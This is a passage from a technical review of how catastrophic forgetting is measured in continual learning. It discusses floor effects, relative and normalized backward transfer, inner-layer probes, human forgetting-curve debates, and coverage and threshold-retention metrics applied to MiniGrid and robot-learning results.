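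A similar pattern appears outside digit recognition. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) tested GEM on predicting engineering quantities from three-dimensional designs. On some benchmarks, GEM forgot even less than a model trained on all the data together, but its overall performance suffered because it adapted poorly to new data. The study attributes the low forgetting to GEM's strong stability. It also notes that limited computing time meant using fewer stored examples, which probably hurt the results. The floor argument predicts low forgetting in a learner that adapts poorly, so the forgetting figures alone can't establish that GEM was good at retaining what it learned.

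*Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) found that making a network shallower and wider lowered both its accuracy on new tasks and its forgetting. The researchers interpret this as trading plasticity for stability. Some of the drop in forgetting would follow from the lower accuracy alone, because a network that learns less has less to forget. But forgetting also fell when the researchers measured it as a share of the earlier score, so the lower accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.

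### Partial learning and earlier knowledge

The bound limits how much a learner can lose on a poorly learned task, but the limit is rarely zero. In the rotation experiment, the unprotected network scored 0.09 on task 1 before any training, 0.28 just after training on it, and 0.21 at the end of the sequence. The final drop is small, but it is about a third of the network's lead over the untrained baseline, and anyone who dismissed the task as unlearned would miss it.

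The score on this task didn't peak on the diagonal, either. It rose to 0.48 over the next three tasks, presumably because they rotated the digits by similar angles. Forgetting measured from that peak is 0.26, more than four times the loss measured by backward transfer. For this argument, a task counts as never learned only if its score stayed near the floor at every stage, not just on the diagonal.

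A high learned score, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the learner acquired the task when it trained on it. The unprotected network already scored 0.64 on the twentieth rotation before training on it, and training raised this only to 0.70. With pretrained models, even more of the learned score can come from before the sequence. Suppose a language model scores 0.70 on a set of questions before the sequence begins, 0.72 after training on that kind of question, and 0.40 at the end. Its score has fallen by 0.32 since that training, which had raised it by only 0.02.

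The bound holds in this case too, because it depends on how high the score was, not on where the ability came from. The loss can reasonably be called forgetting as well, since the model could answer the questions and now can't. But the example shows that the name "learned score" can mislead. To find out whether training on a task taught the learner anything, an evaluator also needs the score from just before that training, R(i − 1,i).

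### What a score at the floor can hide

A learner with accuracy at the floor may still know something about the task, though the argument so far has assumed that it knows nothing. A classifier usually gives each class a probability and answers with the most probable one, and accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four classes. One model assigns a probability of 0.48 to an image's correct class and 0.49 to a wrong one. Another assigns 0.05 to the correct class and 0.70 to a wrong one. Both get the image wrong, so they have the same accuracy, but the first was nearly right.

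Anwar and colleagues propose six finer scores. One is the confusion margin, which is 1 plus the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability given to any class. It is 0.99 for the first model in the example and 0.35 for the second. Another uses the rank of the correct class among all C classes:

true-label rank score = 1 − (rank − 1)/(C − 1).

The first model ranks the correct class second out of four and gets 0.67. The second ranks it last and gets 0.

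They then trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, rehearsing with 2,000 stored images from old classes. When a new task began, accuracy on the old classes dropped to near zero within a few passes through the data, while the confusion margin and the rank score declined gradually. In 31 cases where accuracy on a class was exactly zero, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the highest was 0.85. The median rank score in these cases was 0.65.

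It is less clear how much of this reflects knowledge. With 100 classes, a rank score of 0.65 puts the correct class in about 36th place, whereas a random order would put it around 50th. The network was also still rehearsing old images, which may explain some of what remained. Accuracy was close to zero, as were two of the other scores, which were based only on the probability of the correct class.

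The confusion margin is hard to interpret for tasks that a network never learned. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly, so with 100 classes it might give 0.01 to the correct class and 0.02 to the highest-scoring one. Its confusion margin would be 0.99, the same as for the model that was very nearly right. A high margin at zero accuracy can therefore mean either that the network almost remembers the answer or that its probabilities are nearly uniform. Comparing the margin with its value before training would help distinguish the two cases.

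Still, Anwar and colleagues are right that a network with zero accuracy on a class may know something about it, so accuracy can mislead in two ways. If the network knew the class well and accuracy then fell to zero, some knowledge may survive, in which case the measured loss is too large. If accuracy never rose above zero but the network had begun to rank the correct class higher, later training could erase that progress while backward transfer stayed at zero. A finer score could reveal both, but it would also have a lowest value, and the same bound would apply to it.

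Knowledge can also survive in a network's inner layers after its outputs fail. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish shallow forgetting, the fall in the network's own accuracy, from deep forgetting, the fall in the accuracy of a fresh linear classifier fitted to the frozen inner layers. This classifier is much like the one Kim and colleagues used on language models. Rehearsing a small number of old examples was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting closed only when the network rehearsed nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed hardly any deep forgetting.

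A fresh classifier's accuracy needs careful interpretation because the classifier learns from labelled examples of the old task. It can do well on a task the network never learned if the inner layers happen to separate the classes, as pretrained layers often do. Relearning speed, another possible sign of hidden knowledge, is similarly hard to interpret.

Lanzillotta and colleagues suggested that forgotten examples behave like examples the network never learned. They tested this by looking at the directions in the inner layer that the network uses to tell its current classes apart. In networks trained without rehearsal, the old classes had almost no presence in those directions shortly after a new task began, just like classes from future tasks. A fragile trace of the old classes remained in other directions, but weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights, gradually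 erases it.

Inspecting a network at the end of a sequence may not show whether it forgot a task or never learned it. The evaluator needs an earlier record, and the simplest is the diagonal of the score table.

### Forgetting as a loss of information

All the measures so far treat forgetting as a drop in a task score. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that performance is the wrong basis for judging forgetting, because a learner can perform well with outdated beliefs or lose useful knowledge without any immediate effect on its performance. They define forgetting as a loss of information from the learner's state, whether or not the information was correct.

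The difficulty is to separate this loss from ordinary learning, which also changes what a learner believes. Their solution is to train the learner on its own predictions. First, record what it currently predicts about future data, and call this q. Next, make copies of the learner and train each for k steps on answers sampled from its own predictions. These answers contain nothing that the learner didn't already believe, so on average they should leave its predictions unchanged. Call the average prediction of the copies after this training q*ₖ. The propensity to forget at time t is the divergence between the two, a measure of how much they differ:

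Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ q*ₖ).

If Γₖ(t) is zero, the learner is self-consistent and doesn't forget.

For example, suppose a learner starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, so it predicts heads with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, it would predict heads with probability 2/3 after seeing one head and 1/3 after seeing one tail. It considers the two results equally likely, so its average prediction after one imagined toss is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. This matches its original prediction, so the learner forgets nothing even though each toss changes its beliefs.

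If a learner remembers only the last toss and always gives a repeat a 90% chance, it predicts heads with probability 0.90 after seeing heads. After one imagined toss, its average prediction for heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average changes even though the learner saw no new evidence, because each toss overwrites the memory of the one before.

Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly has zero propensity to forget. Neural networks trained in the usual way don't follow it exactly. To estimate their propensity to forget, the researchers trained copies of a network for up to 40 steps. They found forgetting in classification, regression, generative modelling and reinforcement learning, even when the source of the data didn't change. In a small experiment with changing classes, forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. The fastest training went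 with a moderate amount of forgetting rather than the least.

On this definition, a learner like B can forget a great deal. It may have formed half-right or mistaken expectations about its tasks and then lost them while its scores stayed at the floor. So "a task that was never learned cannot show forgetting" is true of scores, but too strong as a claim about everything that happens inside a learner.

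However, the definition can't replace the score table, because it describes how prone a learner is to lose information at a given moment, averaged over imagined data. It doesn't show whether the learner still remembers task 1, or how much learning the real task 2 harmed that memory. The values also depend on the kind of problem, so an evaluator can't use them to compare a classifier directly with a game-playing agent.

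The definition of forgetting by Sanati and colleagues also doesn't remove the need to measure learning separately. In one of the thought experiments they use to test it, a learner never updates its beliefs, and they conclude that it never forgets because it never acquires anything to forget. The only rules they identify that avoid forgetting entirely are exact Bayesian updating and ignoring all new data. A network frozen at its random starting weights would therefore show no forgetting on their measure or on backward transfer.

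## Forgetting measured relative to what was learned

When two learners each lose half their score, backward transfer makes the loss look larger for the one that had learned more. The obvious remedy is to divide each loss by what the learner had to lose:

relative loss on task i = [R(i,i) − R(T,i)] / D(i).

Researchers disagree about what to use for the denominator D(i). The simplest choice is the learned score, R(i,i). *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses it for each class separately, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) averages it over tasks to get a "forgetting rate". The second paper gives the example of a model that reaches 40% on its first task and later drops to 30%. This model loses fewer points than one that falls from 90% to 75%, but it loses a quarter of its score rather than a sixth.

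Dividing the drop by the learned score assumes that a learner that knows nothing scores zero, which is wrong whenever guessing earns points. On a two-way test, a network that falls from 0.90 to 0.50 is back at chance, but it has lost only 44% of its learned score. If the drop is divided by the learned score minus the chance score, the same fall counts as 100%.

*ARROW* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, corrects for chance differently. It rescales the rewards on each task so that 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 1 is the score of an agent trained on that task alone. Forgetting is then a plain difference between rescaled scores. The rescaling makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but it doesn't remove the floor effect.

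The third choice is the gain made during training on the task, R(i,i) − R(i − 1,i). This gain excludes whatever the learner could already do because of earlier tasks or pretraining. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues proposed it in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) and called the resulting measure relative forgetting.

The table applies all three to earlier cases: task 1 for the unprotected network, on scrambled and on rotated digits, and the invented language model whose score went from 0.70 to 0.72 and then to 0.40. We assume each of the language model's questions has four options, so chance is 0.25.

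| Case | Before, just after, at the end | Loss | Share of learned score | Share of score above chance | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 0.13, 0.78, 0.45 | 0.33 | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| Rotated digits | 0.09, 0.28, 0.21 | 0.07 | 25% | 39% | 37% |
| Language model | 0.70, 0.72, 0.40 | 0.32 | 44% | 68% | 1,600% |

Correcting for chance and dividing by the gain give similar answers for the two networks that started from random weights, but very different answers for the language model. The 1,600% is accurate, since the model lost sixteen times what that training had added, but most of what it lost did not come from that training. The ratio is undefined if training adds nothing, and its sign flips if training lowers the score.

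### Outputs and inner layers

The choice of measure matters most when judging whether a network's inner layers forget. Several studies had concluded that they forget little, because new classifiers trained on those layers recover much of the accuracy lost at the network's output.

Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. Each task had five classes from MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and its own output layer. They measured output accuracy and the accuracy of a fresh linear classifier, and averaged the results over five random divisions of the classes into tasks. On the sixth task, output accuracy fell much further than the fresh classifier's accuracy, as in the earlier studies. But the fresh classifier's accuracy had also risen much less while the network trained on that task, partly because the first five tasks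 had already taught the network useful features. As a share of the earlier gains, the two losses were about equal, at close to 100%.

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Accuracy | Before the task | Just after | Later | Loss | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 96% |
| Fresh classifier | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 94% |

An output layer that has never trained on a task starts at chance accuracy, which is 0.20 for five classes, while the fresh classifier can already use features that the network learned elsewhere.

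The exception was the first few tasks, where relative forgetting rose to about 100% at the output but levelled off well below that in the inner layers after one or two new tasks. To test whether the inner layers had retained these tasks, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with the task in question left out. By the end, a new classifier trained on this network's inner layers did the task almost as well as one trained on the first network's. Most of what had apparently survived from the early tasks could therefore also be learned from the later ones. The errors were too large to rule out that a little information specific to the early tasks also survived.

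Kim and colleagues reported high scores from fresh classifiers for language models. Such a score is evidence of retained learning only to the extent that it exceeds what the same classifier would have scored before the model trained on the task.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the output loses more in absolute terms. A feature can weaken or overlap with others, and later layers can't undo that damage. A feature can also stay intact but be encoded in a way that the old output layer no longer decodes correctly. Refitting the output layer repairs the second problem, so the loss measured with a fresh classifier reflects only the first.

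Absolute loss is still useful to someone who plans to refit the output layer anyway, because they care that the fresh classifier in the invented example still gets 0.56, wherever that ability came from. Relative forgetting measures whether training on this particular task had any lasting effect. It becomes less reliable as the network accumulates general features, because training on each new task then adds less, which shrinks the denominator.

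### Robots with high and low starting scores

The same problem appears in robot learning, even without fresh classifiers. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two large pretrained robot models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three much smaller networks trained largely from scratch. On LIBERO-10, a suite of ten varied tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove, the large models generally learned more, so negative backward transfer (NBT) could penalize them more heavily.

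The study therefore divides by the learned score:

normalized NBT(j) = the average of [R(j,j) − R(i,j)] / R(j,j) over i = j + 1, …, T.

Complete forgetting is now always 1. Tasks with a learned score of zero drop out.

All the robots rehearsed stored samples of earlier tasks. The table shows NBT and average success rate on LIBERO-10 for three store sizes. The study only plots its normalized values, so the percentages here are a rougher version, calculated by dividing average NBT by average success rate. The success rates must be learned scores, because a robot that finished at 0.85 after losing 0.77 would have started above 1.

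| Robot model | 10 samples per task | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.53 of 0.58 (92%) | 0.23 of 0.58 (39%) | −0.07 of 0.56 (−12%) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.77 of 0.85 (90%) | 0.53 of 0.85 (61%) | 0.06 of 0.82 (7%) |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 0.54 of 0.57 (95%) | 0.59 of 0.62 (96%) | 0.20 of 0.46 (43%) |
| BC-Transformer | 0.34 of 0.37 (92%) | 0.38 of 0.40 (95%) | 0.19 of 0.38 (51%) |
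| BC-ViT | 0.35 of 0.37 (94%) | 0.31 of 0.32 (95%) | 0.20 of 0.32 (65%) |

With ten stored samples, GR00T has by far the worst NBT and BC-Transformer the best, but every model lost at least 90% of what it had learned. Ranking them by NBT therefore nearly reverses their ranking by learned score. With 100 samples, GR00T's NBT is still worse than BC-Transformer's (0.53 against 0.38). The ratio corrects this misleading comparison, since GR00T kept over a third of its success rate and BC-Transformer only about a twentieth.

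Dividing NBT by the success rate doesn't help when scores rise. On three other LIBERO suites, with 1,000 stored samples per task, the study also compared the pretrained Pi0 with the same architecture trained from scratch. The version trained from scratch had a lower average success rate (0.66 against 0.86) but slightly better NBT (−0.039 against −0.032). Dividing by the success rate widens its lead, to −6% against −4%, because a small gain is a larger share of a lower score. The gap in NBT is small and may mean nothing, but the ratio doesn't show that the pretrained version was better.

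### Tests that get harder

All these ratios count a fall in score as a loss of learning. In class-incremental learning, a classifier has to choose among all the classes it has been trained on so far, so part of the fall comes from having more classes to choose from. Suppose a classifier learns to recognize tigers when its other options are teapots and bicycles, and a later task adds leopards. It may now mistake some tigers for leopards even if it recognizes tigers as well as before.

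*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that the usual forgetting measure counts such confusion as forgetting. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of image classification methods, drops the measure for this reason and relies mainly on average accuracy. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) raises the same objection and proposes measures that account for the growing difficulty.

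*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) notes that even without continual learning, when a model trains on all its data together, accuracy on a fixed set of test images usually falls as the number of classes grows. The paper's method protects each task's part of the network and almost eliminates interference between tasks, so the forgetting rate it reports comes mainly from the difficulty of telling classes from different tasks apart.

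A correction for chance can account for part of this if the chance level changes along with the test. Suppose a network scores 0.90 when choosing between two digits, and 0.82 on the same images when choosing among all ten. Both scores are 80% of the way from chance to perfect, since (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80 and (0.82 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.80, so by this measure the network has lost nothing. But the chance level depends only on the number of classes, so the correction is the same whether leopards or teapots are added to a test that includes tigers, even though tigers are harder to tell from leopards than from teapots.

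A reference model trained on all the classes together gives a better idea of how hard the new test is. If a continual learner falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on its first two digits, and the reference model falls from 0.95 to 0.90 as the other eight are added, then 0.05 of the learner's fall can be attributed to the harder test. The other 0.10 is still not purely forgetting, because a continual learner may never have seen classes from different tasks, such as tigers and leopards, side by side, and so may never have learned to tell them apart. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) studied this failure separately from forgetting. It redefined forgetting so that each comparison uses a single set of classes, which grows from one comparison to the next, and concluded that forgetting was not the main reason for low performance.

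Hess and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the network's choices to the five classes of the task being tested. This keeps the test equally hard throughout, but the test no longer measures how well the network would do without being told which task an image came from.

### Ratios on barely learned tasks

For the invented learners A, B and C, chance is 0 on every task. If they also scored 0 before training on each task, the three denominators are identical.

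| Learner | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 50% | 35% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 33% | 28% |
| C | 6% | 25% | 6% | 12% |

C now ranks first, which improves on the ranking by backward transfer. But B still ranks ahead of A, and B's percentages mean very little because each score comes from only 20 test episodes. The 50% and the 33% each represent one episode.

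Dividing by a small number magnifies noise as much as it magnifies real losses. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 0.90, and an experimenter tests it twice, on 20 episodes each time. The relative loss will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For an agent whose true rate stays at 0.10, the standard deviation is about 105 points. This figure excludes the 12% of cases in which the agent fails every episode of the first test, because the relative loss is then undefined.

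The ratio also has an asymmetric range, which *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* gives as 1 − 1/R(i,i) to 1. That is −11% to 100% for a learned score of 0.90, but −1,900% to 100% for a learned score of 0.05. A lucky final test on one barely learned task can therefore outweigh real losses on all the others.

Normalized NBT leaves out tasks with a learned score of exactly zero, but this only prevents division by zero. A task with one success in 20 attempts still counts as much as a task with 18. Dividing the total loss by the total learned score would stop a single task from dominating, but B's result would then be 33%, based on a fall from six successes to four. Normalized backward transfer (nBWT) addresses this by counting only tasks that reached a competence threshold.

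### The same dispute in research on human memory

Psychologists argued over how to compare forgetting after different amounts of learning long before the question arose for neural networks. In 1983 Slamecka and McElree had people learn verbal material to one of two levels and tested them at delays of up to five days. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same, so both lost about the same number of items. Slamecka and McElree concluded that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people learned the material.

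Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, disagreed with the definition. He imagined two lumps of radioactive material, of 20 and 10 units, decaying at the same proportional rate. The larger lump loses more units per day, so someone who compared losses by subtraction would wrongly conclude that the decay rate depends on size. But after 0.69 days the larger lump is down to 10 units, and then decays exactly as the smaller one did from the start. Loftus proposed comparing the curves horizontally, by measuring how long memory takes to fall from one given level to another.

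Loftus applied this to a 1929 experiment by Krueger, in which people kept practising a list after they had mastered it. One group did 150% of the practice needed for mastery and another did 200%. Recall took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05 in the first group and 4.1 days in the second, so forgetting was slower after more practice. He found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments.

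Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, showed that "rate of forgetting" had at least four meanings. He used two invented curves, 6e^(−0.5t) + 4 for well-learned material and 4e^(−0.5t) + 1 for less well-learned material, where t is the time since learning. The curves level off at 4 and 1 items, so people never forget those. Here are some values calculated from his curves:

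| | Well learned | Less well learned |
|---|---|---|
| Items recalled at t = 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Items recalled at t = 2 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Items lost | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Loss as a share of the starting score | 38% | 51% |
| Loss as a share of the items that can be lost | 63% | 63% |
| Time to fall from 5.0 items to 4.5 | 1.39 | 0.27 |

People seem to forget well-learned material faster than less-learned material if we subtract the later score from the starting score, more slowly if we divide by the starting score, and equally fast if we first subtract the items they never forget. The horizontal comparison also shows slower forgetting for well-learned material. Wixted argued that these results don't conflict, because they describe different properties of the same curves. The items people never forget are like a classifier's chance level, and subtracting either from the scores changes the result in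 the same way.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

Suppose that learner P's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and learner Q's from 0.40 to 0.20. P lost more in absolute terms, 0.30 against 0.20, but Q lost more relative to its starting score, 50% against 33%. The order reverses again if we compare relative increases in error rate, because P's error rate quadrupled from 0.10 to 0.40, while Q's rose by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80. *The Importance of Being Lazy* defines its forgetting rate for both accuracy and the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, so the same pair of networks could rank differently within one paper.

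Either calculation would be fine if equal changes in the score reflected equal changes in memory, but there is little reason to expect that. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) models a person as recalling an item when its memory strength is above a threshold. The percentage recalled then depends on how many items are near the threshold as well as how fast their strengths decline.

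Suppose memory strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every memory loses 1 unit of strength. If the average starts 2 units above the recall threshold, recall falls from 98% to 84%, a loss of 14 percentage points, or 14% of the initial recall. If it starts half a unit above, recall falls from 69% to 31%, a loss of 38 points, or 55%. If it starts 1 unit below, recall falls from 16% to 2%, a loss of 14 points, or 86%. The memories weakened equally in all three cases, but neither the absolute loss nor the relative loss is the same in all three. A classifier's accuracy involves a similar threshold.

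Psychologists haven't settled whether to measure forgetting as absolute or proportional loss. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, extended Slamecka and McElree's result from words to sequences of tones. They reject proportional loss because it depends arbitrarily on the starting level. That objection has force, but subtraction is also a choice of scale. Wixted thought the right analysis depends on whether a researcher wants to describe performance or the memory underneath it, and the same goes for continual learning. For a factory manager, a 30-point drop in accuracy is the loss that matters, but claims about what a network retains need more care.

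Loftus's horizontal comparison gives the same result under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order, because both learners still pass through the same two levels. An experimenter could count how many later tasks each learner takes to fall from 0.80 to 0.60. This needs frequent tests, and Loftus had to estimate times between his data points. It also assumes that two learners with equal scores are in the same state, which is doubtful for a large pretrained robot model and a small network trained from scratch. Finally, the ranges through which the learners' scores fall must overlap. On task 1, A fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and B from 0.10 to 0.05, so they shared no level and the method cannot rank them.

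## Coverage, loss on learned tasks and the fraction still solved

Dividing each loss by the learned score still left B ahead of A, because a score of 0.10 is uninformative even when used in a ratio. An evaluator can instead leave barely learned tasks out of the average and report how many tasks the learner learned. Lillo and Cheney do this for reinforcement learning. They add three measures to ordinary backward transfer, all based on a competence threshold, the score at which a task counts as learned.

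### The threshold and the three measures

The score in their main experiments is the success rate. To set the threshold for task i, they train fresh networks on that task alone, take the best success rate each one reaches, and average these into S(i). The threshold is

τ(i) = max(0.9 × S(i), τ_min).

If fresh networks reach 0.80 on average, a learner must score at least 0.72. The fixed minimum τ_min matters on tasks that fresh networks rarely solve. If they reach only 0.02, then without a minimum a learner could pass by succeeding once in 50 episodes. The definition does not specify a value for τ_min.

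Coverage is the fraction of tasks whose learned score reached the threshold:

coverage = (number of tasks with R(i,i) ≥ τ(i)) / (number of tasks).

Normalized backward transfer (nBWT) is the average relative change on those tasks only. If E is the set of learned tasks and |E| is their number,

nBWT = (1/|E|) Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)] / R(i,i), with i running over E.

Lillo and Cheney also stop the denominator from falling below a tiny constant, but this has no effect if every threshold is above that constant.

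Threshold retention (TR) is the fraction of all tasks, learned or not, whose final score is at or above the threshold:

TR = (number of tasks with R(T,i) ≥ τ(i)) / (number of tasks).

With a threshold of 0.72 on every task, the three invented learners come out as follows:

| Learner | Tasks learned | Coverage | nBWT | Tasks above threshold at the end | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | −0.51 | 4 | 0.25 |
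| B | none | 0 | undefined | none | 0 |
| C | 1, 3 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 1, 3 | 0.50 |

The nBWT values leave out task 4, the last task, as ordinary backward transfer does. The formula doesn't explicitly exclude it, and including it would improve A's nBWT to −0.38, so a paper should state which version it uses.

B's nBWT should be reported as undefined because there are no learned tasks to average over. B's scores don't support a value of 0, which would mean that it kept everything it learned, or −1, which would mean that it lost everything. Lillo and Cheney treat the missing value as informative, since it shows that the learner never reached the threshold.

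Missing values are harder to handle when an evaluator averages over repeated runs. Replacing them with zeros would count every run that learned nothing as having perfect retention. Dropping them is better, but then the average describes only the runs that learned something, and readers need to know how many there were.

### Five MiniGrid tasks, each visited twice

Lillo and Cheney tested ten methods on their sequence of five MiniGrid tasks and five revisits. They chose the tasks so that each would add a new skill:

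1. **Go to object.** The agent has to stand next to the right object and signal that it has finished, according to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, an entry in the MiniGrid documentation.
2. **Fetch.** The agent has to pick up the one of two objects that its instructions name.
3. **Key and door.** It has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.
4. **Blocked door.** It also has to move an obstacle out of the way.
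5. **Maze.** It has to search for a hidden key among obstructions and then carry out a long series of steps.

All ten methods used the same learning algorithm and the same main training budget, and each ran 20 times. Scratch starts a new network on every visit to a task. Scratch-Reuse starts a new network only on the first visit, then saves it and reuses it on the revisit. Finetune trains one network throughout. Finetune-Reset also keeps its weights between tasks, but clears the learning algorithm's record of recent updates at each new task. EWC works as in the digit experiments. L2Init and DFF (deep Fourier features) both aim to preserve plasticity. L2Init penalizes weights for moving away from their starting values, and DFF changes the function each unit applies to its input. S&P (shrink and perturb) shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little noise before each task.

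TeLAPA, the method the paper introduces, keeps many networks per task. After training on a task, it makes 1,000 slightly altered copies and archives about 256 that still succeed but behave differently from one another. When the next task arrives, it briefly tries a varied selection of archived networks and starts from the most promising one. TeLAPA-Static leaves out the updates that keep the archived networks comparable as new tasks arrive.

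| Method | Mean success on revisits | BWT | Coverage | nBWT | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.374 | −0.283 | 0.33 | −0.748 | 0.02 |
| Scratch-Reuse | 0.525 | −0.054 | 0.30 | +0.009 | 0.24 |
| Finetune | 0.588 | −0.262 | 0.37 | −0.695 | 0.14 |
| Finetune-Reset | 0.576 | −0.263 | 0.33 | −0.709 | 0.15 |
| EWC | 0.487 | −0.014 | 0.41 | −0.021 | 0.05 |
| L2Init | 0.178 | −0.134 | 0.11 | −0.469 | 0.02 |
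| DFF | 0.388 | −0.101 | 0.09 | −0.212 | 0.01 |
| S&P | 0.586 | −0.291 | 0.40 | −0.414 | 0.12 |
| TeLAPA-Static | 0.507 | −0.294 | 0.38 | −0.702 | 0.12 |
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | −0.303 | 0.50 | −0.629 | 0.25 |

TeLAPA has the worst backward transfer of the ten methods, although it also has the highest success rate, coverage and TR. L2Init (−0.134) and DFF (−0.101) seem to forget far less, but they reached the threshold on only 11% and 9% of tasks, compared with 50% for TeLAPA. L2Init averaged 0.178 on revisits. If it scored about the same just after learning each task, its loss of 0.134 was about three quarters of the most it could have lost.

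L2Init and DFF still rank above TeLAPA on nBWT, which counts only learned tasks, but their averages cover very few tasks. Each method had 100 chances to learn a task, from 20 runs of five tasks. If coverage counts each task once, L2Init learned about 11 and DFF about 9. At least 9 L2Init runs and 11 DFF runs therefore learned nothing and have no nBWT. TeLAPA's average covers about 50 learned tasks, probably including some that the other two never learned. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both methods being compared had learned.

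Scratch-Reuse has almost no loss because it stores each task's parameters, and as *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* points out, methods that do this effectively avoid forgetting. TeLAPA also stores its old networks, so its large loss suggests that the final test used its current network without retrieving an archived one. The archive may still contain good solutions to the earlier tasks. Lillo and Cheney attribute TeLAPA's advantage to learning more tasks initially and recovering them more effectively on revisits, rather than to avoiding forgetting.

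They also tried the tasks in a scrambled order, with the key and door first and the blocked door last. TeLAPA-Static and TeLAPA had the highest coverage (0.92 and 0.91) but the most negative backward transfer (−0.688 and −0.671), so ranking by backward transfer alone would make them the bottom two of the ten methods. L2Init and DFF again lost little and had the lowest coverage.

Backward transfer is easier to interpret when two methods have the same coverage. In the scrambled order, EWC and S&P both had coverage of 0.81. Backward transfer was −0.287 for EWC and −0.550 for S&P, and nBWT was −0.345 for EWC and −0.798 for S&P. EWC therefore seems to have retained more, unless the two methods learned very different tasks. However, EWC averaged only 0.420 on revisits, compared with 0.776 for S&P, as expected from the stability–plasticity dilemma.

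A simpler safeguard is to report the two scores behind each difference, so that readers can see whether a small drop started from 0.90 or from 0.10. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) does this in its main figures, which give the success rate on the first set of tasks before and after later training. It reports the signed difference in an appendix.

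### How much of TR is recent practice

TR almost certainly counts the task that the learner has just practised, so it doesn't measure retention alone. In a longer experiment by Lillo and Cheney, with eight tasks each visited twice, Scratch had a TR of 0.12, with a confidence interval of ±0.00. Scratch ends the sequence with a network trained only on the last task. One task in eight is 0.125, so this is the TR we would expect if the last task is included and Scratch passed it in every run. L2Init, DFF and S&P had the same TR and confidence interval.

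In the five-task sequence, a learner that remembers nothing can therefore have a TR of up to 0.20 if it does well on its final visit to the maze. Lillo and Cheney also give success rates for each revisit, which we can use to estimate roughly how much the maze adds to TR. If each run either solves the maze or fails almost completely, the share of runs above the threshold is close to the average success rate, and the maze adds about a fifth of that rate to TR.

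| Method | Success on the maze revisit | Estimated contribution to TR | Reported TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Finetune | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Finetune-Reset | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| DFF | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| TeLAPA-Static | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| TeLAPA | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The table leaves out Scratch-Reuse, which saves a network for each task, and three methods whose per-task scores don't match the main results. The estimate is crude, but it accounts for most of TR in nearly every row. For TeLAPA, it attributes only about 0.05, or a quarter of a task per run, to the four earlier tasks together. Most of TeLAPA's lead over the other methods in this table comes from how well it did on the task it had just practised.

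In the reversed order, which ends with "go to object", DFF had a TR of 0.12 but coverage of only 0.06. At least half of the tasks above the threshold at the end had therefore been below it after their first training, so their final scores can't come from DFF retaining what it first learned. If 12 of the 20 runs passed only "go to object", on its final visit, TR would be exactly 0.12.

In a further experiment, with simulated running and hopping robots, Lillo and Cheney use the abbreviation TR for "transfer recovery". Unlike a fraction of tasks, transfer recovery can be negative, so those values aren't comparable with the ones above.

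### Which visit the learned score comes from

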